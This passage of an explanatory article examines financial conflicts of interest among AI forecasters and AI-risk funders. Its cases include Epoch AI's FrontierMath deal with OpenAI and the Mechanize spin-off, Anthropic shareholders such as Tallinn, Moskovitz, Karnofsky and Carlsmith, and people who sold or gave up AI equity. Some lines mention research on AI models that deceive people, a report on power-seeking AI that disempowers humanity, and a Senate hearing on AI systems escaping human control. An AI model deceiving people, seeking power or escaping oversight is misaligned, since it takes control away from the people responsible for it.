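Even if OpenAI kept the promise, it could still benefit from having the answers by testing its models repeatedly. Suppose a laboratory makes 20 versions of a model, each able to solve a quarter of such problems, and tests them all on 250 problems. If chance affects each version separately, most will score between 20% and 30%, and the best will average about 30%. A laboratory that reports only the best score will overstate that version's ability by about five percentage points, without training on the answers. Repeated testing can also speed up research by showing which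 changes work. Rivals without the problems had neither advantage, which made comparisons between companies less fair.

Epoch's remedy was a hold-out set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Besiroglu's apology could suggest that this set already existed, but Glazer said at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it, and Epoch described it as nearly finished in its official clarification. The set therefore could not have been used to check o3's score when OpenAI announced the result.

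Fifty problems are enough to reveal a large exaggeration, but too few to distinguish a model that solves 25% of such problems from one that solves 20%. A model that can solve 25% would usually get between 7 and 18 right, while one that can solve 2% would get about one. OpenAI would see the questions, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them, although there is no suggestion that it did.

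OpenAI benefited from the secrecy whether or not its score was accurate. In December 2024 readers could easily have taken FrontierMath for an independent test, and learning who owned the problems would have given them more reason to be cautious about the result. Sevilla later conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results.

### What Epoch said about Mechanize

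Epoch did not immediately comment when Dyos asked about Mechanize in April 2025. Seven weeks after the launch, Sevilla wrote that Epoch was "not a company incubator" and that it was natural for staff to move on. He said four employees, including Besiroglu, had left for the startup. He added that another Epoch co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to create Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people.

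Sevilla stayed at Epoch, but his views were closer to those of Mechanize's founders. When critics questioned him after the launch, he replied that he had helped start Epoch partly to learn about AI risk, had become more sceptical of it as he learned more, and on balance supported faster development. He stressed that these were personal opinions and that his staff's views varied.

It is unclear whether any money passed between Epoch and Mechanize. Sevilla wrote that if staff wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch, "we might negotiate deals with them at a fair price". US law would have required a fair price, because Epoch is a tax-exempt charity and such charities may not transfer assets to insiders for less than they are worth. Sevilla did not say that Epoch had made any such deal with Mechanize. Epoch's public list of donors and clients does not include Mechanize, but the list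 may omit small contracts and was not designed to record sales of software or data.

Mechanize's business grew out of subjects its founders knew from Epoch. In January 2025 Epoch was developing a benchmark of how well models use a computer, and by June it had run trial benchmarks on software engineering and remote work. In its launch announcement, Mechanize promised "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data" covering computer use and long office tasks. Such benchmarks can also serve as training environments.

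The founders must have done some planning for Mechanize while Besiroglu and Erdil were still on Epoch's staff, but they could have done it in their own time. This overlap does not show that they built any of Mechanize's products at Epoch, and there is no public evidence that they used Epoch's code, data or paid hours for the company.

### Whether charitable money paid for a startup

A commenter in Leong's thread about Mechanize summarised the grievance, writing that Open Philanthropy had given Epoch $9 million because AI might kill everyone, and that three people from Epoch had then started a company that could make this more likely. The $9 million matches the total of the first three grants in the table.

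The grant records partly support both sides. Open Philanthropy classified the grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so critics are right that the funder hoped to reduce danger. But it described the funded work as research on trends in machine learning, to help people understand the pace of progress and forecast its economic effects, and Epoch published that research. The grant descriptions did not require Epoch's staff to believe that AI was dangerous or restrict where they could work afterwards.

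Any direct subsidy was probably small. If two employees on $200,000 a year had each spent three months of working time on the startup, it would have cost Epoch $100,000, less than 1% of the four grants combined. The reputations and contacts the founders took with them were worth far more, but staff gain some of both at any employer.

Leong was more concerned about trust than salaries. He argued that forecasting institutes need staff with varied opinions, including people who worry little about AI, and that outsiders need to be able to share information with them. If those staff later use what they learned to speed up AI, institutes will become warier of hiring such people and outsiders warier of sharing information. Another participant replied that Epoch could not recruit people who disagreed about AI and expect them all to agree on which jobs were ethical. An institute that hired only people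 who feared AI would produce biased forecasts.

Barnett replied to Leong that the benefits of faster AI to people alive today outweigh the likely harm, and that automating software engineering would probably not cause a runaway acceleration in AI research. Donors who care about human welfare have lost nothing if he is right. If Leong is right about the danger, Barnett's sincerity does not reduce the harm, but it makes this more a disagreement about AI than a betrayal of donors.

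Leong expected the episode to make it harder for Epoch to raise money, but so far it has not done so with Epoch's main funder. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $8.5 million in the month Mechanize launched and another $26 million in 2026, about twice the total of the four early grants. By 2026 the funder knew what the founders had done and evidently still thought the research worth funding, so it is hard to argue that it misunderstood what it was supporting. The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath have a stronger complaint, because Epoch withheld a fact that some of them would have wanted to know before they agreed to work.

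Charitable money may also have helped AI laboratories without Mechanize's involvement. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, whose core problems belonged to OpenAI. Better problems help the public judge AI models, but they also help OpenAI develop its own. Sevilla writes that Epoch will take on work that might advance AI if the work's main purpose is to improve public understanding.

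### Epoch's present rules

After the FrontierMath dispute, Epoch promised to tell contributors in advance who was paying and who would see their work. Sevilla also committed Epoch to keeping ownership of future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access to them. Epoch now says it discloses all industry sponsorship and data-access agreements. Since June 2025, it has also added a question about editorial independence to the list it uses when choosing clients.

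Epoch AI applies the disclosure rule to its Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into a single measure of each model's capability. It acknowledges that Google DeepMind supported the underlying research, and says that Epoch alone has full rights over the index. Readers can take the connection into account when they see a Google model ranked highly. Epoch also continues to work for OpenAI, which hired it in 2026 to audit FrontierMath's data.

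Epoch names its clients but does not publish what they pay, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on the companies whose models it tests. Its grants are large enough that it could probably do without any one laboratory's money. Coefficient Giving's funding would be much harder to replace, and a funder concerned about advanced AI has more reason to pay for research on it when progress seems fast.

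Epoch also owns shares in AI and chip companies, which it describes as part of a diversified portfolio without giving their value or naming the companies. *Our Funding* used to mention the shares under the heading "Conflict of Interest". Epoch now discusses them on its donations page, under the question "Do you invest in AI?" It explains that if AI advances quickly, the shares will rise and Epoch will have more money when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a research charity, but it also means that Epoch gains when investors become more optimistic about AI, and its publications can influence their opinion.

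Neither page includes a rule on what Epoch's employees may own. Epoch may have an internal rule, but readers cannot tell whether its forecasters hold AI shares, or whether staff who know a model's score before publication may trade on it.

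## Forecasters and AI-risk funders with money in Anthropic

Anthropic raised much of its early money from the AI-risk community, and several prominent people who warn about advanced AI now profit when the company grows. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz funded AI safety work and invested in Anthropic in 2021. Holden Karnofsky published AI forecasts and directed grants at a funder while married to Anthropic's president, and Joe Carlsmith left that funder to work at Anthropic. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, which gave these interests a public price.

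### Why so many of them have a stake

Anthropic's founders, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI in late 2020. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, write that the founders were partly worried that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety research. A donor who shared that worry had a reason to back them even without expecting a profit. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych*, effective altruism helped bring in much of the company's early venture capital. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, invested $500 million. Its stake later sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers.

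Employees also own shares, which Anthropic encourages them to donate. According to one employee, the company adds three dollars for every dollar of equity that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their holding. It matches later staff's donations one to one, on up to a quarter. An early employee who donated half of a $10 million holding would therefore send $20 million to charity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares and that the company plans to put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. If some of this money reaches charities that work on AI risk, their staff will have an interest in Anthropic's success even if they own no shares.

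Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC (2026), names Aschenbrenner's hedge fund among the significant investors in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round.

### What the listing changed

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares that staff and others have a right to acquire later.

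Before the listing, the share price changed only at funding rounds, and employees had few chances to sell. One came in May 2025, when Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of people who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Now anyone who knows how many shares a person owns can calculate their value at any moment. On the first day, the price ranged from $92.72 to $115.10, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*, so the value of 10 million shares varied by $224 million.

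Most existing holders signed lock-up agreements that end in stages, so they can't yet sell freely. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* and Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* give the main dates.

| Holder | When they may sell |
|---|---|
| Employees | 10% of their shares from the first day of trading, and another 35% after the first quarterly results |
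| Investors with less than 0.5% of the company | In stages from 15 December 2026 |
| The seven founders | A small part in the offering itself, and most of the rest only after 365 days |

After the first two opportunities to sell, most employees must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. For many employees, this must be at least 60 days ahead. A researcher who discovers a serious safety problem therefore can't quickly sell before the public hears of it. But if she has already scheduled a sale, publishing the problem could lower the price she receives, so the plans do more to prevent insider trading than bias.

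As the lock-ups end, keeping the shares will become a choice. An employee in 2025 had no way to sell most of her stake, but by late 2027 few holders will still be in that position.

The listing also leaves many holdings private. US rules require a prospectus to name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares, but smaller investors don't have to disclose their stakes.

### Jaan Tallinn

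Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, was well known for his fears about AI before Anthropic existed. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, described him as the technology investor who had arguably done the most about the danger. He had helped found two organizations that work on existential risk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. In 2020 he told CNBC that humanity had a one-in-six chance of not surviving the century. He took the figure from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimate covered all causes, including AI and engineered pandemics.

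In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Rzeczpospolita attributes the whole sum to him, but Moskovitz and others also took part. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* cites a CNBC report that, according to people familiar with the investment, he did not expect a profit and wanted to support a company that put safety first. This explanation is second-hand and flattering, though it fits what he had said and funded for years.

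Anthropic named Tallinn as the lead investor when it announced the round, so his stake has always been public, though its size has not. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) quotes him as saying that several later rounds had considerably diluted the percentage stake held by his investment company, Metaplanet.

Reports that he could make tens of billions of dollars are therefore guesses. At the offer price, each 1% of Anthropic was worth about $15 billion, so a $20 billion stake would be about 1.3% of the company. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* notes that he may have sold shares. Tallinn declined to comment on his gains.

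In March 2023, Tallinn signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He held a large stake in Anthropic, which was training its own models. A long halt would probably have made his shares less valuable, so his signature is good evidence that the investment had not silenced him. But a short halt might have helped Anthropic, because OpenAI was ahead and its rivals could have used the six months to catch up with GPT-4.

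Tallinn has continued to warn about AI. On the podcast Manifold, whose host introduced him as an early investor in Anthropic, he said the main danger was an AI that could build its own infrastructure and improve itself, and no longer needed people. Such warnings do less financial harm to a shareholder than they seem to. Anthropic's prospectus says that advanced AI could pose existential risks, and investors still paid more than the company first asked. A shareholder's call to stop training is therefore a better test of independence than a statement that AI is dangerous.

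### Dustin Moskovitz

Facebook co-founder Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which Tuna chairs. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre.

The couple's interest in AI risk is older than their stake in Anthropic. They helped give $1 million to the Future of Life Institute about a decade ago, and their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. Ajeya Cotra's timeline model, which shaped much of Open Philanthropy's thinking, dates from 2020. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic the following year, so the investment can't have produced that forecast. NDTV Profit writes that he invested through Open Philanthropy, but Forbes describes the investment as his own. Forbes's account is more likely, since the couple later moved the stake into a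 nonprofit, which would have had little point if a philanthropic organisation already owned it.

They made this transfer in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes that they wanted any large return to go to philanthropy and wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) likewise describes a vehicle that will reinvest the returns. Anthropic disclosed Moskovitz's part in the 2021 round when it announced the round, but he and Tuna funded AI-safety work for about four years while they still owned the stake personally.

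The transfer removed Moskovitz's personal interest in the shares, but his philanthropy still gains if they rise. Forbes put the stake at about $500 million, which was about 0.8% of Anthropic if Forbes was using the March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion, or about 0.3% if it was using that September's valuation of $183 billion. At the offer price those percentages would be worth roughly $12 billion and $4 billion, although later funding rounds will have diluted them and the nonprofit may have sold some shares. Even the lower figure is about a fifth of the roughly $21 billion that the couple and their foundation had in late 2025. A campaign that persuaded governments to restrict AI laboratories severely could therefore leave them with much less to give away, including for malaria and clean water.

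Tuna's public position on regulation is consistent with this interest, but it isn't good evidence that the interest influenced her. She compared AI to nuclear energy and said early accidents had led the United States to regulate nuclear energy almost out of existence. In her view, more thoughtful rules at the start could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. An Anthropic shareholder could support that position, but so could someone with no shares who wants the benefits of AI and fears a disaster.

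### Holden Karnofsky

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, and for years he was the person most responsible for its work on AI. Before Dario and Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic, Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela, and the couple lived with Dario, her brother. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships in 2017 on its public page about its grant to OpenAI, because Dario then worked there. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board that year and stayed until 2021.

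After his wife co-founded Anthropic, Karnofsky told readers that he was married to its president and had "a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI via my spouse". This let readers take the marriage into account, but it gave no amount. The same wording applied when Anthropic was worth around half a billion dollars in 2021 and when it was worth $1.5 trillion in 2026. The seven founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake Reuters valued at nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If they split that stake equally, each founder's share would be worth about $21 billion.

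Daniela Amodei and the other founders sold about 3.4 million shares each in the offering, for about $280 million each. They have promised 80% of their equity to charity, but according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO*, the prospectus describes the pledges as revocable and not legally binding. If she keeps the pledge in full and her stake is of average size, her household would still have about $4 billion tied to Anthropic's share price.

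This interest does not appear to have shortened Karnofsky's timeline. In 2016 he wrote that there was at least a 10% chance within 20 years of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2021, the year Anthropic was founded, he put the chance at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. His two estimates for 2036 are almost the same, and the second was cautious by the standards of people who work at AI laboratories.

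Karnofsky's policy views are harder to separate from his interests. He was an early supporter of having AI companies commit to specific safety measures before their models reach dangerous levels of ability. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. This approach lets a careful company keep developing AI, which suits Anthropic better than a ban would. It also appeals to anyone who thinks governments will not act in time.

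Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on that policy, after stepping away from Open Philanthropy. The company did not announce the hire. Mathews and Goldman reported it a month later, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile, and Anthropic confirmed it. The move was quieter than readers might have expected, given how promptly he had made earlier disclosures, though his marriage was already public.

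Anthropic has since weakened the policy. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained in October 2026 that the third version dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Dario Amodei replied, in an exchange that Zvi republished, that Anthropic needed the flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as keeping its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026 while it built better safeguards. The weaker commitment favours shareholders, including Karnofsky's family. But Calvin did not attribute the change to Karnofsky, and any company in a close race would be tempted to make it, whoever wrote its safety policy.

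### Joe Carlsmith

Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote a long report for Open Philanthropy in 2021 on whether AI systems might seek power and permanently disempower humanity. He put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% the next year. He owned no Anthropic equity then. In late 2025 he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help shape Claude's character and the constitution that describes it.

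Carlsmith raised the conflict of interest himself when he announced his move to Anthropic. He wrote that he already owned publicly traded shares that tend to rise with the AI industry, and that he would try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its equity lose value. He accepted that some risk of distorted incentives would remain.

A reader asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity, arguing that someone who evaluates Claude's character should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the danger was real. He wrote that a decision in favour of safety could cost employees a great deal of money, especially if Anthropic ever had to drop out of the AI race. But he planned to accept the equity for now and reconsider as he learned more about the job. He wanted to be able to donate some of it, and he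 also mentioned his own security, his freedom to choose later work and the possibility of raising children.

This account is unusually candid, since most people who defend such holdings mention only the good they will do with the money. But it does not solve the problem, because Carlsmith himself will decide whether his equity has begun to affect his judgement, and that decision will become more expensive as the shares vest and if their price rises. He has not published the size of his grant. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, has instead pledged to donate his equity, as Zvi noted on the day of the listing. Carlsmith also discussed whether laboratories should pay their safety staff in cash.

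Another Anthropic employee wrote in the discussion that equity barely affected his decisions. He said he never noticed himself thinking about his shares when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. A critic replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it.

His better argument was that giving up his shares would change little, because he would still want Anthropic to prosper. He wanted its wealth to go to good causes, and his colleagues owned far more equity that they intended to donate to similar causes. If he is right, pledging shares to charity, as the founders have done, removes personal enrichment as a reason to hope that Anthropic succeeds but leaves a sincere and possibly stronger one.

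Participants also disagreed about whether owning shares makes a person's warnings more persuasive. One suggested that people inside the company may find a colleague's argument for a costly precaution more convincing if she would lose money by it too. Outside the company, many people believe that AI labs talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, and they are likely to discount a warning from any shareholder. Carlsmith's estimates are less open to that suspicion because he published them years before he had shares.

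### The charge against Open Philanthropy

Some members of the AI-risk community think these connections have made its largest funder unreliable. When the funder was still called Open Philanthropy, one critic wrote that nobody could trust it to do a good job on AI safety. He said it was reluctant to try to stop AI companies from building dangerous systems, or to pay others to try. He pointed to Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, but he was also troubled that senior people at the funder were friends with senior people at Anthropic. He agreed with the economist Bryan Caplan that friendship is often a bigger conflict of interest than money.

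There is a good case for this. Moskovitz could put his shares in a nonprofit within months, but nobody can transfer a friendship or a marriage. A grantmaker who funds a campaign to shut down a friend's company will strain the friendship, whatever happens to the share price. Friends also influence which arguments a person hears first and whose good intentions she takes for granted. The Anthropic employee who played down his equity said much the same about himself. He thought living in Berkeley or San Francisco affected people's views far more than their shares did. Another participant replied that this was a reason to guard against both. One advantage of friendship over shares is that people who know a laboratory's leaders well may learn things about it that a stranger would not.

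Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, also distrusted Open Philanthropy, but mainly because he thought it avoided anyone who might embarrass Moskovitz, including groups even slightly to the right of centre, as Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. Habryka thought grantees took a slight risk if they said outright that Anthropic was harmful and should stop, but he added that the funder had become more reasonable about this and that its worst failures were in other areas. He warned that he was partly speculating. He also had an interest of his own, since his organisation could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money.

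Others partly defended the funder. One commenter criticised it for steering talented people towards testing models and writing company safety policies, which he attributed to a bias towards trusting the laboratories. But he also thought its staff might honestly be less certain than he was that disaster was close, and he credited it with building the field when few others cared. Another participant doubted that a blacklist existed and suggested that Open Philanthropy made few technical grants because there were few good projects outside the laboratories.

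According to Habryka, the research groups ARC and METR tried to avoid taking money from Open Philanthropy because of a conflict of interest between ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, and Cotra, who worked there. They turned to other donors, which left less money for organisations that Open Philanthropy would not support.

The funder's treatment of OpenAI offers a rough comparison. Habryka wrote that the funder became fairly relaxed about criticism of OpenAI once relations broke down over the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but remained somewhat sensitive about criticism of Anthropic. Personal relations could explain the difference, or the funder may simply have concluded that Anthropic was the more responsible company.

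Tallinn invested in the same funding round as Moskovitz and kept at least part of his stake in private hands, but he still signed the call for a pause. That makes money a less likely explanation for any reluctance than friendship or politics.

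## People who risked, sold or pledged their holdings: Kokotajlo, Hogarth and Coxon

Tallinn called for a pause in AI training while he still owned Anthropic shares. Three other people who have warned about AI risked, sold or pledged their holdings. Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024 to sign an agreement with OpenAI, although he expected to lose his equity as a result. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, sold stakes in AI companies when he took charge of the British government's work on AI safety. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 before earning any of its shares, and later promised to give away the proceeds of his OpenAI shares.

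### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit terms

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", according to *OpenAI Exodus*, an account of that spring's departures.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. Under their employment contracts, staff who refused to sign a "general release" when they left could lose even their vested units. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over past events. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed, in a Vox article that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, that OpenAI's version also banned former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed.

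The secrecy made former employees' opinions of OpenAI hard to interpret. If one of them praised the company or kept quiet about it, listeners did not know that she might lose millions of dollars by criticising it.

The terms may not have been legally binding. A commenter on the forum post *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees* argued that a company cannot add a lifelong ban on criticism at the end of a job without offering something new in return. The commenter had not seen the contracts or researched California law. Even if the argument was right, an employee who relied on it would have risked her savings on the outcome of a court case.

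Kokotajlo estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, though he found it hard to value. He wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI later, but did not yet know what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. Afterwards he wrote that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Another forum user considered raising money to replace part of what Kokotajlo had lost, to set a precedent for others.

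OpenAI backed down within days of Piper's article in May 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said he had not known about the clause and called it one of the few things that had genuinely embarrassed him at OpenAI, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the ban on criticism.

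*OpenAI Exodus* also called on OpenAI to promise in writing that all former employees could take part in future share sales. OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so its staff depended on sales that the company organised. The company could have stopped a critic from selling her equity, without cancelling any of it, by excluding her from these sales.

Kokotajlo therefore probably kept his equity. *OpenAI Exodus* states that he gave it up, but it predates the company's letter. If he has not sold the units or given them away, he has a large financial interest in OpenAI. Investors valued the company at about $80 billion in spring 2024 and $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). That is an almost 16-fold increase, although any stake he kept will have grown less because OpenAI issued new shares. OpenAI's letter may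 also have restored the roughly $1 million that Aschenbrenner gave up by refusing to sign, if his equity had vested.

Kokotajlo runs no fund but may own a valuable stake in an AI laboratory, so he is a weaker comparison for Aschenbrenner than he first appears. But he lengthened his timeline in 2025, then shortened it after METR published new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Zvi reports that by November 2026 he expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. If his equity had been determining his forecasts, he would have had no reason to lengthen his timeline.

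Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*. A nonprofit has no owners who can profit from its success, so he has no financial stake in it like the one Aschenbrenner has in his fund. But like Epoch, it may raise money more easily when donors think AGI is close, whatever investments its staff hold.

### Hogarth's sale of his AI shares

Hogarth co-founded the concert service Songkick and the venture capital firm Plural, and had reportedly invested in more than 40 startups by 2023, according to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?*. According to Tech Monitor, he had also co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018, which reviews the past year's progress and makes predictions for the next. In April 2023 he published an essay in the *Financial Times* about the race to build "God-like AI", in which he disclosed that he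 had invested in AI companies.

Two months later the government made him chair of its AI Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built such models or safety tools for them.

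The department's register of his interests, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, lists four investments that conflicted with the job: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. Anthropic and Stability AI build models, while Conjecture and Lakera work on making AI safe or secure. Including the safety companies was sensible, because a chair who persuaded governments to demand more safety testing could have increased their sales and profited from his own warnings.

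By February 2025 Hogarth had sold his stakes in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He had also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, although the department did not think it conflicted with his role. He formally kept shares in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from them.

The department based the sale price on what the shares were worth when Hogarth became chair in June 2023, even if he sold them later. If a stake was worth £100,000 on that date and £500,000 when he sold it, he would receive £100,000. Without this rule, he could have profited from anything he did as chair that raised the share price before the sale.

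The rule could cost a seller a great deal. Anthropic's value rose about 24-fold between March 2025, just after the register recorded Hogarth's sale, and its listing in November 2026. He gave up that gain, along with any rise between June 2023 and the sale. The register does not give the size of his stake, so outsiders cannot calculate how much he gave up.

Hogarth also agreed not to pass on confidential information and to stay out of government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. He remained a partner at Plural, but he could not take part in its decisions to buy or sell shares in companies directly within the Institute's scope. He could take part in the Institute's work on Anthropic because he had sold his stake in the company. This was a practical advantage of selling, since a chair excluded from decisions about the leading laboratories could have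 done little of the job.

The UK government let another AI adviser keep his shares. He agreed to take no part in investment or public purchasing decisions, and not to change the size of his holdings without written permission from the department's most senior official. These rules make it hard for an adviser to trade on what he learns in government. But he still gains if his advice raises the value of his shares, and he needs permission to sell them and remove that interest.

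Hogarth, too, still had an interest in the growth of AI after his sale. He was a director of Oriole Networks, which develops optical links for AI data centres. The department asked whether a company was within the Institute's scope, which is a narrower question than whether it would gain if AI advanced faster. This was a reasonable standard for an official who oversaw tests of particular models, but a reader of his predictions about the whole industry would also want to know about his other investments.

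The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published the register in October 2024, 16 months after his appointment. Until then, it had announced what kinds of companies he would sell his stakes in but had not named them.

### Coxon's resignation and pledge

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had previously spent about three years at OpenAI, working on the stage of training in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. By the next day, X had counted more than 115 million views of his post, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

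According to the article's headline, Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. He had worked there for only four months, and employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest. For example, an employee granted $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years would have nothing if she left after four months, but $500,000 if she left after six. Coxon gave up a first installment like this, along with everything he could have earned by staying longer. Kokotajlo, by contrast, risked equity he had already earned.

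Coxon left unvested shares behind, as anyone who changes jobs does, but his timing made this unusually expensive. Anthropic listed ten weeks after he resigned, and most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

Coxon told Mills he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He also told her he still had equity in OpenAI, which plans to list its shares in 2027. He has not disclosed how much he owns.

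On 9 November, at Stanford University, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon why he had not given up this stake. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon agreed it was "blood money" but replied, "I like money, bro." He said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. When Reich suggested that donating it would give him more moral credibility, Coxon agreed, but said Reich could also stop asking the question.

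People on social media ridiculed the answer, and a few days later Coxon changed his mind. He told the news agency AFP that he had committed to giving all proceeds from his shares to AI safety organisations, which he did not name. The pledge covers his OpenAI shares, since he never owned any in Anthropic.

Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic equally when he resigned, although his OpenAI stake gave him some reason to criticise Anthropic, whose troubles could benefit OpenAI. He has since called for political action to slow both companies down, which would probably make his shares less valuable. His advice therefore went against his financial interest even before he made the pledge.

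Coxon's pledge will remove his personal interest only when he carries it out. He may not be able to sell until OpenAI goes public or organises a sale, and he could change his mind before then. Tech executives have a poor record of giving away their fortunes, and the historian Benjamin Soskis told KSL that few have "actually managed to empty the safe". Coxon's fortune is surely much smaller and easier to give away.

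Coxon plans to work for a nonprofit, possibly on AI safety. If he donated to that nonprofit, its budget and perhaps his salary would depend partly on OpenAI's share price. He could avoid this by giving only to organisations where he does not expect to work.

He has also said he may return to an AI lab, because he is not convinced that leaving was better than staying to do safety research. A job there would probably come with new equity.

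### What each step removed

A financial interest and the appearance of one do not always disappear together, as the three cases show.

| Step | Financial interest | Appearance of a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's terms | Unchanged if he kept his equity | Much reduced, because people thought he had lost it |
| Hogarth sold his stakes | Removed in the companies he sold, but not in AI generally | Partly reduced in 2023, and further when the register came out |
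| Coxon left before his shares vested | None in Anthropic; unchanged in OpenAI | Reduced by reports that he had given up his equity |
| Coxon pledged his OpenAI shares | Removed once he donates the proceeds | Reduced as soon as he made the pledge |

Kokotajlo refused in order to be able to speak, not to remove a financial interest. He succeeded, and according to Zvi, he testified in autumn 2026 at a Senate hearing on AI systems that escape human control. But readers who think he has no stake in OpenAI may trust his forecasts for the wrong reason. He could easily correct this by stating what he still owns.

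Hogarth's sale did the most to remove a specific conflict of interest, although it attracted much less attention than the other two cases. He sold his shares at an old price, and a government department agreed the terms and recorded the result, so nobody had to rely on his own account of the sale.

None of these steps necessarily slows AI down. When Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares, somebody else bought them. A resignation has a more direct effect because the company loses a skilled worker, though it can usually hire another. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

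### Whether a costly warning is more accurate

Zvi rejects the idea that AI companies encourage talk of extinction as marketing. If they did, he argues, they would not discourage their staff from discussing it, and worried employees would not feel they had to resign before speaking. This is a good argument against the claim that people like Coxon are advertising for their employers. Coxon left Anthropic before he could profit from its shares, and he asked governments to restrain the company.

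Coxon's financial sacrifice does not show that his warning is true, since people have given up far more than money for false beliefs. A speaker can also gain attention, admiration and new work from a warning that costs him money, although there is no evidence that Coxon resigned for these reasons. He told AFP that the response had surprised him.

His resignation post contained two claims that require different evidence. He wrote that people who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is partly a report about his colleagues, whom he had worked with and listened to. Such a report depends heavily on the witness's honesty, so his personal sacrifice makes it more credible.

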